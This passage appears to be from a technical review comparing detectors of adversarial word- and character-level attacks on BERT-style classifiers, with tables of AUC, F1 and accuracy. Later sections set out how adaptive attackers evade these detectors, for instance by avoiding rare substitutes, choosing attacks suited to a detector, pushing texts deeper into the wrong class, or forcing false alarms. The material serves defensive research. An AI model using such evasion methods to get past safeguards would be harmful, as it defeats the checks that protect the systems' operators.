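Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with FGWS and perplexity on two classifiers, four datasets and four attacks. Excluding TF-adjusted on SST-2, which had too few successful attacks, RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations. The table gives the AUC for attacks on BERT, in per cent. The plain Gaussian uses all 768 features and all the training texts, without RDE's two corrections.

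| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | Plain Gaussian | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 76.9 | 87.1 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 71.7 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| IMDb | BAE | 67.3 | 70.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| IMDb | TF-adjusted | 67.9 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 98.7 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 91.0 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| AG News | PWWS | 89.5 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 95.4 |
| AG News | BAE | 73.0 | 71.3 | 92.8 | 96.9 |
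| AG News | TF-adjusted | 73.3 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 76.6 | 87.0 | 66.5 | 96.4 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 74.2 | 91.0 | 66.9 | 94.9 |
| Yelp | BAE | 65.2 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 96.2 |
| Yelp | TF-adjusted | 63.1 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 96.4 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 73.1 | 73.6 | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 73.4 | 86.7 | 78.4 | 86.6 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 67.0 | 60.3 | 76.8 | 81.0 |

On IMDb, FGWS drops from 90.8% for PWWS to 70.9% for BAE, an attack that doesn't depend on rare words. RDE stays between 95% and 99% for all four attacks. It does best on TF-adjusted, the attack that human judges found hardest to spot. This may be because TF-adjusted's strict limit on substitutes produces texts that only just cross the decision boundary, where clean texts are rare under RDE's model.

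On Yelp with BERT, the plain Gaussian scores about 67%, while RDE, which adds the two corrections, scores about 96%. With RoBERTa, the plain Gaussian already reaches 94.5% to 96.3%, so its weakness depends on the classifier. On IMDb, where the tests separate the two corrections, the reduction to 100 directions brings most of the improvement, and leaving out the outliers adds about another point.

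RDE's advantage over FGWS is less uniform at a threshold somebody might use than it is in AUC. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught more attacks than RDE in five of the 30 combinations, all with PWWS. Three of the gaps were between 0.4 and 2.3 points. The other two, both on SST-2, were 25.6 points with BERT (79.9% against 54.3%) and 13.1 points with RoBERTa (80.8% against 67.7%).

The AUCs for that BERT test are nevertheless almost equal, probably because FGWS leaves a text unchanged if it contains no rare words. The classifier's confidence then doesn't drop, so every such text scores zero. FGWS can't rank these texts against each other, so it does no better than guessing once the threshold is low enough to include them. That lowers its AUC but doesn't affect a defender who uses a stricter threshold.

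The same effect explains why perplexity has a higher AUC than FGWS in ten of the 30 combinations, all on AG News or SST-2, even though FGWS catches more attacks in all 30 at a false positive rate of 10%. At that rate, perplexity's TPR ranges from 77.1% for TextFooler on AG News to 12.7% for TF-adjusted on Yelp; flagging texts at random would catch 10%.

Short sentences are hard for all these methods. At the same false positive rate, RDE caught only 66.1% of TextFooler's attacks and 48.0% of BAE's on SST-2 with BERT. FGWS caught fewer, at 60.8% and 34.7%. Neither would protect a classifier of short reviews very well.

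RDE also works on misspellings. Yoo and colleagues altered 3,000 texts with the character-level attack of Pruthi and colleagues. On IMDb and AG News, RDE's AUC was between 90.9% and 92.9%, while perplexity's was between 55.0% and 71.3%. They did not test a spelling corrector, the obvious simple detector for this attack.

DISP was not either. But RDE can be compared with a newer discriminator, RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues later tested on the same collection of attacks, because the two papers' figures for FGWS are nearly identical. At a false positive rate of 10%, RTD-Guard caught an average of 98% of the attacks on BERT across IMDb, AG News and Yelp, and RDE caught 95%. RTD-Guard did better in 11 of 12 cases, with its largest lead on PWWS.

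### Removing one word at a time

Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), introduced in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, needs only the classifier's output. Let y* be the label that the classifier f gives to a text x. WDR replaces the word x_i with a marker for unknown words, runs the classifier again, and computes

WDR(x_i, f) = f(x \ x_i)_y* − max f(x \ x_i)_y, over all classes y ≠ y*

where f(x \ x_i)_y is the logit for class y without the word. The score is the lead that the original label keeps over its closest rival. If it is negative, removing that single word has changed the label.

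In one example, a negative IMDb review begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later mentions "a sick joke". The attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labelled the review positive. The table shows the scores for both versions.

| Word removed | Original review | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
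| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

"Worst" is the most important word in the original, but the review is so clearly negative that the classifier still labels it correctly without that word. In the altered version, removing either of the attacker's words restores the correct label. Even removing "absolutely", which the attacker did not change, cuts the wrong label's lead from 4.02 to 0.79.

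The detector sorts the scores of all the words in a text, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 29 small decision trees. The trees learn to distinguish the lists of clean texts from those of altered texts. Sorting discards the order of the words, and the detector doesn't use the words themselves. The number of classes doesn't matter either, so a detector trained on film reviews can work on news.

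This was tested with two WDR detectors, both trained on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One was trained on attacks on IMDb and the other on attacks on AG News. Neither was trained further for other attacks, classifiers or datasets. FGWS's frequency threshold was tuned on the same two sets of attacks, so both methods started with the same information. The next table summarises the 28 comparisons. IGA is an improved version of the genetic attack, and the last column shows WDR's average lead in percentage points of F1.

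| Attack | Comparisons | WDR ahead | FGWS ahead | Average lead of WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6.8 |
| IGA | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 |
| BAE | 6 | 6 | 0 | 30.2 |

The paper's text lists 22 wins and five losses, but its tables show 23 and five. On average, WDR leads by 9 points, mostly because of BAE. The two methods are nearly level on PWWS, the attack both had seen. The results for RDE follow much the same pattern.

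The comparison is uneven because the false positive rates differ. For PWWS on IMDb, WDR caught 94.2% of the adversarial reviews and FGWS caught 82.7%. The F1 scores imply that WDR wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean reviews and FGWS only 2% to 4%, so some of WDR's extra detections come from a looser threshold. That can't explain the results for BAE, where WDR caught 96.3% and FGWS 50.2%. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, FGWS caught only 62.1% of BAE's attacks on IMDb even when it could flag 10% of the clean reviews.

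WDR raises many false alarms on short texts. On single sentences from film reviews, its F1 for PWWS was 74.1% and its TPR 85.1%, which means it flagged more than a third of the clean sentences. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* offers a good explanation. The label of a sentence such as "a wonderful film" depends on one word, so removing that word changes the label even if nobody has tampered with the sentence.

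The paper also suggests lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 where missed attacks would be disastrous. This raises the TPR from 95.2% to 98.4%, reportedly with a loss of less than 2 points of precision and little added harm if attacks are rare and false alarms do little damage. But that precision is evidently an average over clean and adversarial texts. The share of clean reviews wrongly flagged rises from 10.5% to 17.7%. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, only about 5% of the flagged texts would be attacks, compared with 8% at the old threshold.

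It is also unclear how much the trained part contributes. XGBoost had an F1 score of 92.4%, and five other kinds of model used in its place scored between 90.4% and 92.0%. An analysis of the trees found that the first three scores in the sorted list mattered most. A fixed rule that flags a text whenever removing one word changes the label might therefore do nearly as well on long reviews, but none of the experiments tested this.

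### How far does the embedding move?

WDR sees only the final scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, looks one step further inside. It takes the average of the classifier's last hidden layer over all tokens as an embedding e of the whole text, and measures how far this moves when a word disappears:

1. GPS computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each word's embedding. The length of the gradient is the word's importance score.
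2. It picks the 20 most important words and masks them one at a time, which gives a new embedding e_k for each.
3. The sensitivity of word k is s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k), where cos is the cosine similarity. It is 0 if masking the word leaves the direction of the embedding unchanged.
4. A small neural network receives the sensitivity and importance of each word in their original order, with zeros for words outside the top 20, and decides whether the text is adversarial.

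The network is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sequence from both ends. It has about 257,000 parameters, far fewer than BERT. In one example, an attacker changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" moved the embedding by 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original moved it by 0.014.

That factor of two is typical. Averaged over all experiments, masking a word moved the embedding of an adversarial text 1.9 times as far as that of a clean one. The ratio barely depended on which words GPS masked. It was 1.93 for the words with the largest gradients and 1.88 for words picked at random. The instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the words the attacker changed, which agrees with the drop for "absolutely" in the WDR example.

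The tests covered all 18 combinations of three datasets (AG News, IMDb and Yelp), two classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and three attacks. Each detector was trained on 5,000 texts, half of them adversarial. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each attack, averaged over the six pairs of dataset and classifier. The last columns show two detectors from 2023 for comparison, TextShield and the loss-sharpness detector.

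| Attack | GPS, random words | GPS, gradients | TextShield | Loss sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 71.0 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler | 78.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepWordBug (letters) | 83.4 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

GPS is the most accurate detector on TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but the loss-sharpness detector is more accurate in four of the six BertAttack cases. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* claims an accuracy of over 85% in its abstract. This holds for the average of 88.5%, but five of the six BertAttack results are lower, and the worst is 75.5%, for DeBERTa on IMDb.

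Choosing words by gradient instead of at random adds 9 to 12 points of accuracy. But the random version gives every chosen word an importance of 1, so its network has only the sensitivities to learn from. The gain could come from the importance scores as much as from masking better words. A fairer control would mask random words and keep their true importance scores.

In a related analysis, detection of word-level attacks improved when a method ranked the altered words higher, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for BertAttack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug, there was no clear relationship (−0.10). Finding the altered words, the original purpose of DISP's discriminator, therefore seems to help with synonyms, even for a detector that never checks whether a word suits its context.

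GPS is a trained detector, so attacks missing from its training data are a concern, as they were for RAPID. The next table shows its F1 when the training and test conditions match and when they differ, followed by the two competing detectors' scores in the new conditions.

| Trained on → tested on | GPS, matching | GPS, new | TextShield, new | Loss sharpness, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → IMDb | 88.3 | 87.8 | 80.6 | 75.5 |
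| IMDb → Yelp | 90.2 | 85.5 | 84.8 | 76.5 |
| TextFooler → DeepWordBug | 90.4 | 91.5 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 94.3 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| TextFooler → BertAttack | 90.4 | 83.9 | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| BertAttack → TextFooler | 84.4 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepWordBug → BertAttack | 94.3 | 64.9 | 72.9 | 83.9 |
| BertAttack → DeepWordBug | 84.4 | 86.2 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 88.6 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 75.8 |
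| DeBERTa → RoBERTa | 85.2 | 88.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 |

GPS has the best or equal best score in nine of the ten cases. In the other, it was trained on misspellings and tested on BertAttack, and its F1 was 64.9%, below the 66.7% that a detector would score by flagging every text in a balanced test. Training on word-level attacks prepares GPS for misspellings, but the reverse is not always true. The loss-sharpness detector, which learns only a threshold, performs about the same across attacks, but its threshold transfers poorly to a new dataset or classifier.

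These experiments included no simple detector. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* justifies this by citing earlier studies in which its two rivals outperformed DISP, FGWS and WDR. It also used a version of TextShield rebuilt from the published description, because no official code was found. That GPS beats FGWS can therefore only be inferred from how each compares with a third detector, though it is likely for BertAttack because FGWS is weak on substitutes that fit the context.

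### Gradients, sharpness and depth

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures each word's influence on the prediction in four gradient-based ways and trains a small LSTM on each. In its tests with BERT, the combined detector has a higher F1 than FGWS in all 12 combinations of attack and dataset, for example 92.7% against 80.8% for PWWS on IMDb, although it never trains on the attack used in the test. But the paper takes its FGWS figures from earlier papers. Those for TextFooler on AG News and on IMDb are identical (an F1 of 86.0% and a TPR of 77.6%), and both match the result that *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* gives for DistilBERT on IMDb, so at least one is for the wrong dataset and both are for the wrong classifier.

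The loss-sharpness detector, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the small change to a text's embeddings that increases the classifier's loss the most. If a tiny change raises the loss steeply, the text probably lies near a boundary, and the detector flags it. The detector must solve a small optimisation problem for each text but needs no second network.

Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023), in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, train a detector on the classifier's attention (how much weight it gives each word when processing the others), its gradients, and word frequencies. They report a median F1 of 92% over four datasets, with seven attacks that alter letters, words or both. The system also logs the words it flags as suspicious and passes difficult cases to a human analyst, which RDE's likelihood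 score alone would not help with.

Like RDE, two detectors from 2023 don't need examples of attacks. UAPAD, by Gao and colleagues, adds a precomputed disturbance to each text's embeddings and checks how the prediction changes. Colombo and colleagues, in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, score a text by how deep its features lie inside the cloud of training texts, without assuming that the cloud is Gaussian.

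### The price of watching

A detector that reads only the text can run without access to the classifier. The detectors in this table also need information from it, and some need a lot of computing time.

| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | Altered texts | Passes through the classifier per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | confidence, word counts from the training data | to choose δ | 2 |
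| RDE | features, training texts | none | 1 |
| WDR | logits or confidence | 1,200 to 1,500 | 1, plus 1 for each word |
| GPS | last hidden layer, gradients | 2,500 | 21, plus the gradient |
| TextShield | gradients | 2,000 per class | four gradient methods |

A company that rents its classifier can't use RDE, GPS or TextShield. It can still use WDR if the classifier returns probabilities, since the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. But for an IMDb review of median length, the company would have to pay for 162 queries with WDR, compared with two with FGWS and one without a detector.

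With full access, detection takes less computation. GPS can mask five words instead of 20 or more and still keep over 98% of the F1 that it reaches with 50. Shen and colleagues measured about 60 milliseconds for TextShield's detector, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT itself. RDE adds no further passes, so it needs the least computation of these methods for a defender who owns the classifier and its training data.

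There is little direct evidence on how much a detector that already reads the text gains from access to the classifier. The closest comes from TCAB, where adding features from inside the classifier raised balanced accuracy by only a few points, and not at all on SST-2, where RDE is also weakest. The large leads in this section are over FGWS and perplexity. A text-reading discriminator trained on the attacks being tested might leave much less room for improvement, but none of the studies of RDE, WDR and GPS included one.

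## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

The tests described so far use a static attacker, who tries to fool the classifier and ignores any detector. Real attackers may find out about the detector because its developers have published the method or because some of the attackers' texts keep getting blocked. An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to look for a text that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

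A detector's score against a static attacker is an upper estimate of its score against an adaptive one. An attacker can usually alter a text in more than one way that makes the classifier mislabel it. A static attacker uses the first version it finds, while an adaptive attacker can discard versions the detector flags and keep looking. Suppose a detector catches 90% of adversarial texts, and the attacker can produce ten adversarial versions of the same message. If the detector's misses were independent, at least one version would get through with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Versions of one message resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 10% unless the detector always flags either all ten or none.

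In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published detectors of altered images at three levels of knowledge: the attacker is unaware of the detector, knows how it works but not its learned parameters, or knows everything. With full knowledge, they evaded all ten. One detector was a neural network trained to put altered images in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but every attack that took it into account succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. An attacker who didn't know its learned parameters still succeeded 98% of the time by training a substitute network on separate data. Detectors built from a second network or extra layers did worst overall. The most resistant detector relied on randomness, and 98% of the attacks designed for it succeeded.

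An attacker has fewer options with text than with images, because every change to text is visible. The image results are a good reason to expect that a text detector's scores, measured on static attacks, would fall once the attacker adapts to the detector, but they don't show by how much.

### Avoiding rare words

An attacker who knows about FGWS can try to avoid rare substitutes. Mozes and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment that limited the attacks to substitutes as common as the words they replaced. They report that this substantially affected the attacks' performance because fewer candidates remained, but they give no figures.

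So evading the rule leaves the attacker fewer options, and some texts that could be attacked before no longer can be. The experiment does not measure how many of the remaining attacks FGWS would catch, which a defender needs to know. Equal frequency is also a stricter condition than FGWS imposes. In the horror-film review described earlier, FGWS missed the change from "old" to the much rarer "ancient". Evading FGWS may therefore restrict the attacker less than the experiment suggests.

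Choosing among published attacks is a mild form of adaptation. The success and detection rates that Yoo and colleagues measured for BERT on IMDb give a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from it. The table shows the percentage of attempts that fool the classifier, and the percentage that also pass each detector at a 10% false positive rate.

| Attack | Fools BERT | Also passes FGWS | Also passes RDE |
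|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99 | 15 | 3 |
| PWWS | 97 | 11 | 12 |
| BAE | 64 | 24 | 4 |
| TF-adjusted | 11 | 3 | under 1 |

An attacker who knows which detector is in use can choose an existing attack to suit it. BAE is much weaker than PWWS against BERT alone, but it gets past FGWS about twice as often as PWWS does. Against RDE, PWWS is the better choice.

### When the attacker can query the detector

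Wang and colleagues, who introduced Randomized Substitution and Vote, ran a fuller test in which the attacker could query the detector as well as the classifier. They used a CNN on AG News. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the final labels, after any correction by the detector. The last row repeats the averages for a static attacker.

| Attack | No detector | FGWS | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
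| Genetic | 43.6 | 48.3 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 45.4 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 42.7 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 34.8 | 50.7 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 50.9 | 89.4 |
| Average, adaptive attacker | 38.8 | 47.6 | 84.8 |
| Average, static attacker | 36.8 | 77.1 | 86.0 |

(The two averages without a detector should be equal. They differ because the paper gives 34.8% for TextFooler here and 24.8% in its main results, and one of these is probably a misprint.)

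FGWS raised accuracy by about 40 points against the static attacker but by only about 9 against the adaptive one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can easily avoid low-frequency words. This seems to conflict with the preliminary experiment, in which avoiding them weakened the attacks substantially. One possible reason is that the victim model, a CNN, is easier to fool than RoBERTa, so an attacker can lose many candidates and still succeed. Another is that FGWS itself sometimes makes harmful replacements, which an attacker who sees the final label can exploit.

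Wang and colleagues left DISP out of this test because running its extra models during the attacks would have taken too much computation. The test therefore cannot show whether FGWS still outperforms DISP when the attacker adapts to each detector.

The vote lost only about one point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its randomness, which makes it harder for an attacker to find good substitutions. A randomised detector also held up best in the image results. That detector still caught 60% of the images altered by the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it, but their second attack, which allowed for the randomness, succeeded 98% of the time. The second attack needed changes about five times as large on small colour photographs, but these were still invisible to people. The test of the vote used five standard attacks on one dataset and one classifier. An attack designed around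 the vote's randomness might do better, so 84.8% may be an upper estimate too.

### Attacks aimed at RDE

RDE works because adversarial texts tend to lie just across the boundary between two classes. Yoo and colleagues strengthened TextFooler and PWWS so that the altered texts ended up further inside the wrong class. This attacker knows how RDE works but does not have the classifier's parameters. The table gives AUC on IMDb as a percentage. "Repaired" marks results for a modified version of RDE under the strengthened attack.

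| Attack | Classifier | RDE, static | RDE, strengthened | RDE, repaired | FGWS, static | FGWS, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | 97.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| TextFooler | RoBERTa | 98.6 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 90.5 |
| PWWS | BERT | 95.2 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| PWWS | RoBERTa | 97.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

RDE loses 3 to 6 points, while FGWS gains 1 to 2.5 and overtakes it in the last row. The perplexity detector also gains 2 to 6 points. The strengthened attacks change more words, which probably makes them easier for FGWS and the perplexity detector to detect. They also need more queries. For TextFooler against RoBERTa, the average per text rose from 625 to 786.

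FGWS's gains aren't evidence that it is robust, because this attacker adapted only to RDE. RDE's losses may also be worse than they look, because Yoo and colleagues report only the AUC for these attacks, not the share that RDE catches at a practical threshold.

The repair changes the classifier slightly. Yoo and colleagues took 80 adversarial texts from ordinary static attacks that RDE had already detected, and trained the classifier for five short steps to be as uncertain as possible about them. This recovered between about a quarter and two thirds of the lost AUC and left RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text almost unchanged (95.1% before, 95.2% after). But RDE then loses part of its appeal, which was that it needed no examples of attacks.

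An attacker with full access to the classifier can easily evade RDE, according to Yoo and colleagues. They approximated this attacker by altering each text until the classifier was completely wrong about it. Scored automatically rather than by human readers, the resulting texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals. They should therefore be easier to spot for a human reader or a detector that ignores the classifier's features. But an attack that targeted RDE's likelihood score directly might damage the text less.

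Carlini and Wagner found a similar trade-off for a density detector on handwritten digits. Evading it required changes to the images that were nearly twice as large, enough that people could begin to notice them. On colour photographs, the same detector failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

### Causing false alarms

Some attackers may want the detector to raise false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where human moderators check every post that the detector flags. If an attacker can make the detector flag posts that the classifier has labelled correctly, the moderators waste their time and may stop trusting the detector.

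Rusert's attack adds words to a text so that the detector flags it but the classifier still gives the right label. The attacker can query both models. The main tests covered FGWS, WDR and UAPAD on four datasets, with three classifiers for each. The table gives the average percentage of texts that each detector wrongly flagged, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Detector | Before the attack | After the attack |
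|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 17 | 80 |
| WDR | 25 | 63 |
| UAPAD | 23 | 62 |

The attack worked best on short texts. On the two collections of single sentences from film reviews, the detectors' accuracy fell by more than 50 points on average, compared with 37 on AG News and IMDb.

Somebody has altered these texts, so a perturbation discriminator would be right to flag them, but they are false alarms for a detector meant to find adversarial text, because the classifier still labels them correctly. Three annotators also judged some of the texts. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of the texts from this attack, 67% of those from PWWS and 87% of the unaltered ones.

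Rusert retrained WDR's detector on texts from the attack, but this did little to help when the attack was run again on new film-review sentences. With RoBERTa as the classifier, WDR's accuracy on the attacked texts rose from 11.0% to 16.4%. With two other classifiers, it rose by 8 to 9 points but reached only about 12%.

### Is a learned discriminator harder to evade than a published rule?

A learned discriminator is harder for an attacker to predict than FGWS. Anyone can read the FGWS rule and estimate from public text which words are rare. The discriminator's output for each word depends on context and on weights that the defender can keep private, so the attacker may have to send many texts to learn what it misses. The defender can limit the number of queries and retrain the discriminator when a new attack appears.

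These advantages may be small in practice. Zhou's group has released the code for DISP, and the film reviews it was trained on are public, so an attacker could train a similar discriminator. In the image experiments, a substitute of this kind was enough to evade the detector. RTD-Guard uses a public ELECTRA discriminator, so an attacker can obtain an exact copy. Retraining also barely helped WDR. A learned detector may share the basic weakness of the classifier it protects, since small changes can mislead both. Carlini and Wagner give this as the reason second networks did so badly.

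One advantage of a rule over a trained discriminator is that the defender knows what an attacker must give up to evade it. Evading FGWS entirely means avoiding rare words, but nobody can say in advance what evading DISP would require.

No experiment tests both FGWS and a discriminator that reads the text against attackers who adapt to each, so the question remains open. Rusert's results come closest, and there the trained detector, WDR, held up better than FGWS. But WDR learns from changes in the classifier's output instead of the text, and the attacker was trying to cause false alarms. Judging by DISP's running time in the ADFAR tests, the computation it requires would slow an attacker down only somewhat. FGWS clearly lost most of its protection in one adaptive test. The image results suggest that DISP may be vulnerable too, but how much protection it would lose is unknown.

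The strong results of newer detectors don't show how well they work against an attacker who knows the detector. In their tests of RTD-Guard, Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the victim classifier for labels and confidence, and they mention no access to the detector. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* presents a detector that masks words, replaces them with a language model's guesses and checks whether the classifier's label changes. On AG News, it beats FGWS by 7 to 19 points of F1, depending on the attack and the classifier, but these results come from standard attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. Both sets of scores are therefore upper estimates, like those for DISP and FGWS.

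### Using different detectors together

The attacks that weakened RDE made texts easier for FGWS and perplexity to detect, so a defender could combine two different detectors and flag a text if either one detects it. Yoo and colleagues did not measure such a combination, but their figures limit how often a static attack could beat it. An attack must get past both detectors, so its success rate cannot exceed the lower of the two detectors' miss rates in the earlier table. For BAE, at most 4% of attempts would get through, compared with 24% for FGWS alone. For PWWS, the limit is 11%, and the actual rate would be between 1% and 2% if the two detectors' misses were independent.

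Combining detectors causes more false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 10% of clean texts, together they would flag between 10% and 20%, or 19% if their errors were independent. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but each detector would then miss more attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested an extreme case, an image detector with several stages that rejected an image if any stage flagged it. The first stage alone flagged about 40% of clean images, and the whole detector flagged more than 90%.

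Requiring two signals to agree has the opposite effect. Rusert tested a combination of this kind, in which the final verdict also depends on the classifier's confidence. Adversarial texts often leave the classifier unsure, whereas texts designed to cause false alarms do not. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9 on AG News, FGWS's accuracy on these false-alarm texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection rate for PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. This is a good tradeoff against these two attacks, but the strengthened attacks on RDE move texts further into the wrong class. That would probably make the classifier more confident, and the check could then dismiss a correct warning.

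Neither the calculation nor the confidence check covers an attacker who adapts to the whole combination. A similar problem arises in detecting watermarks, hidden signals that identify machine-written text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that using a private detector alongside a public one catches attacks that evade the public one alone, but that an attacker who accounts for both recovers some of the lost success.
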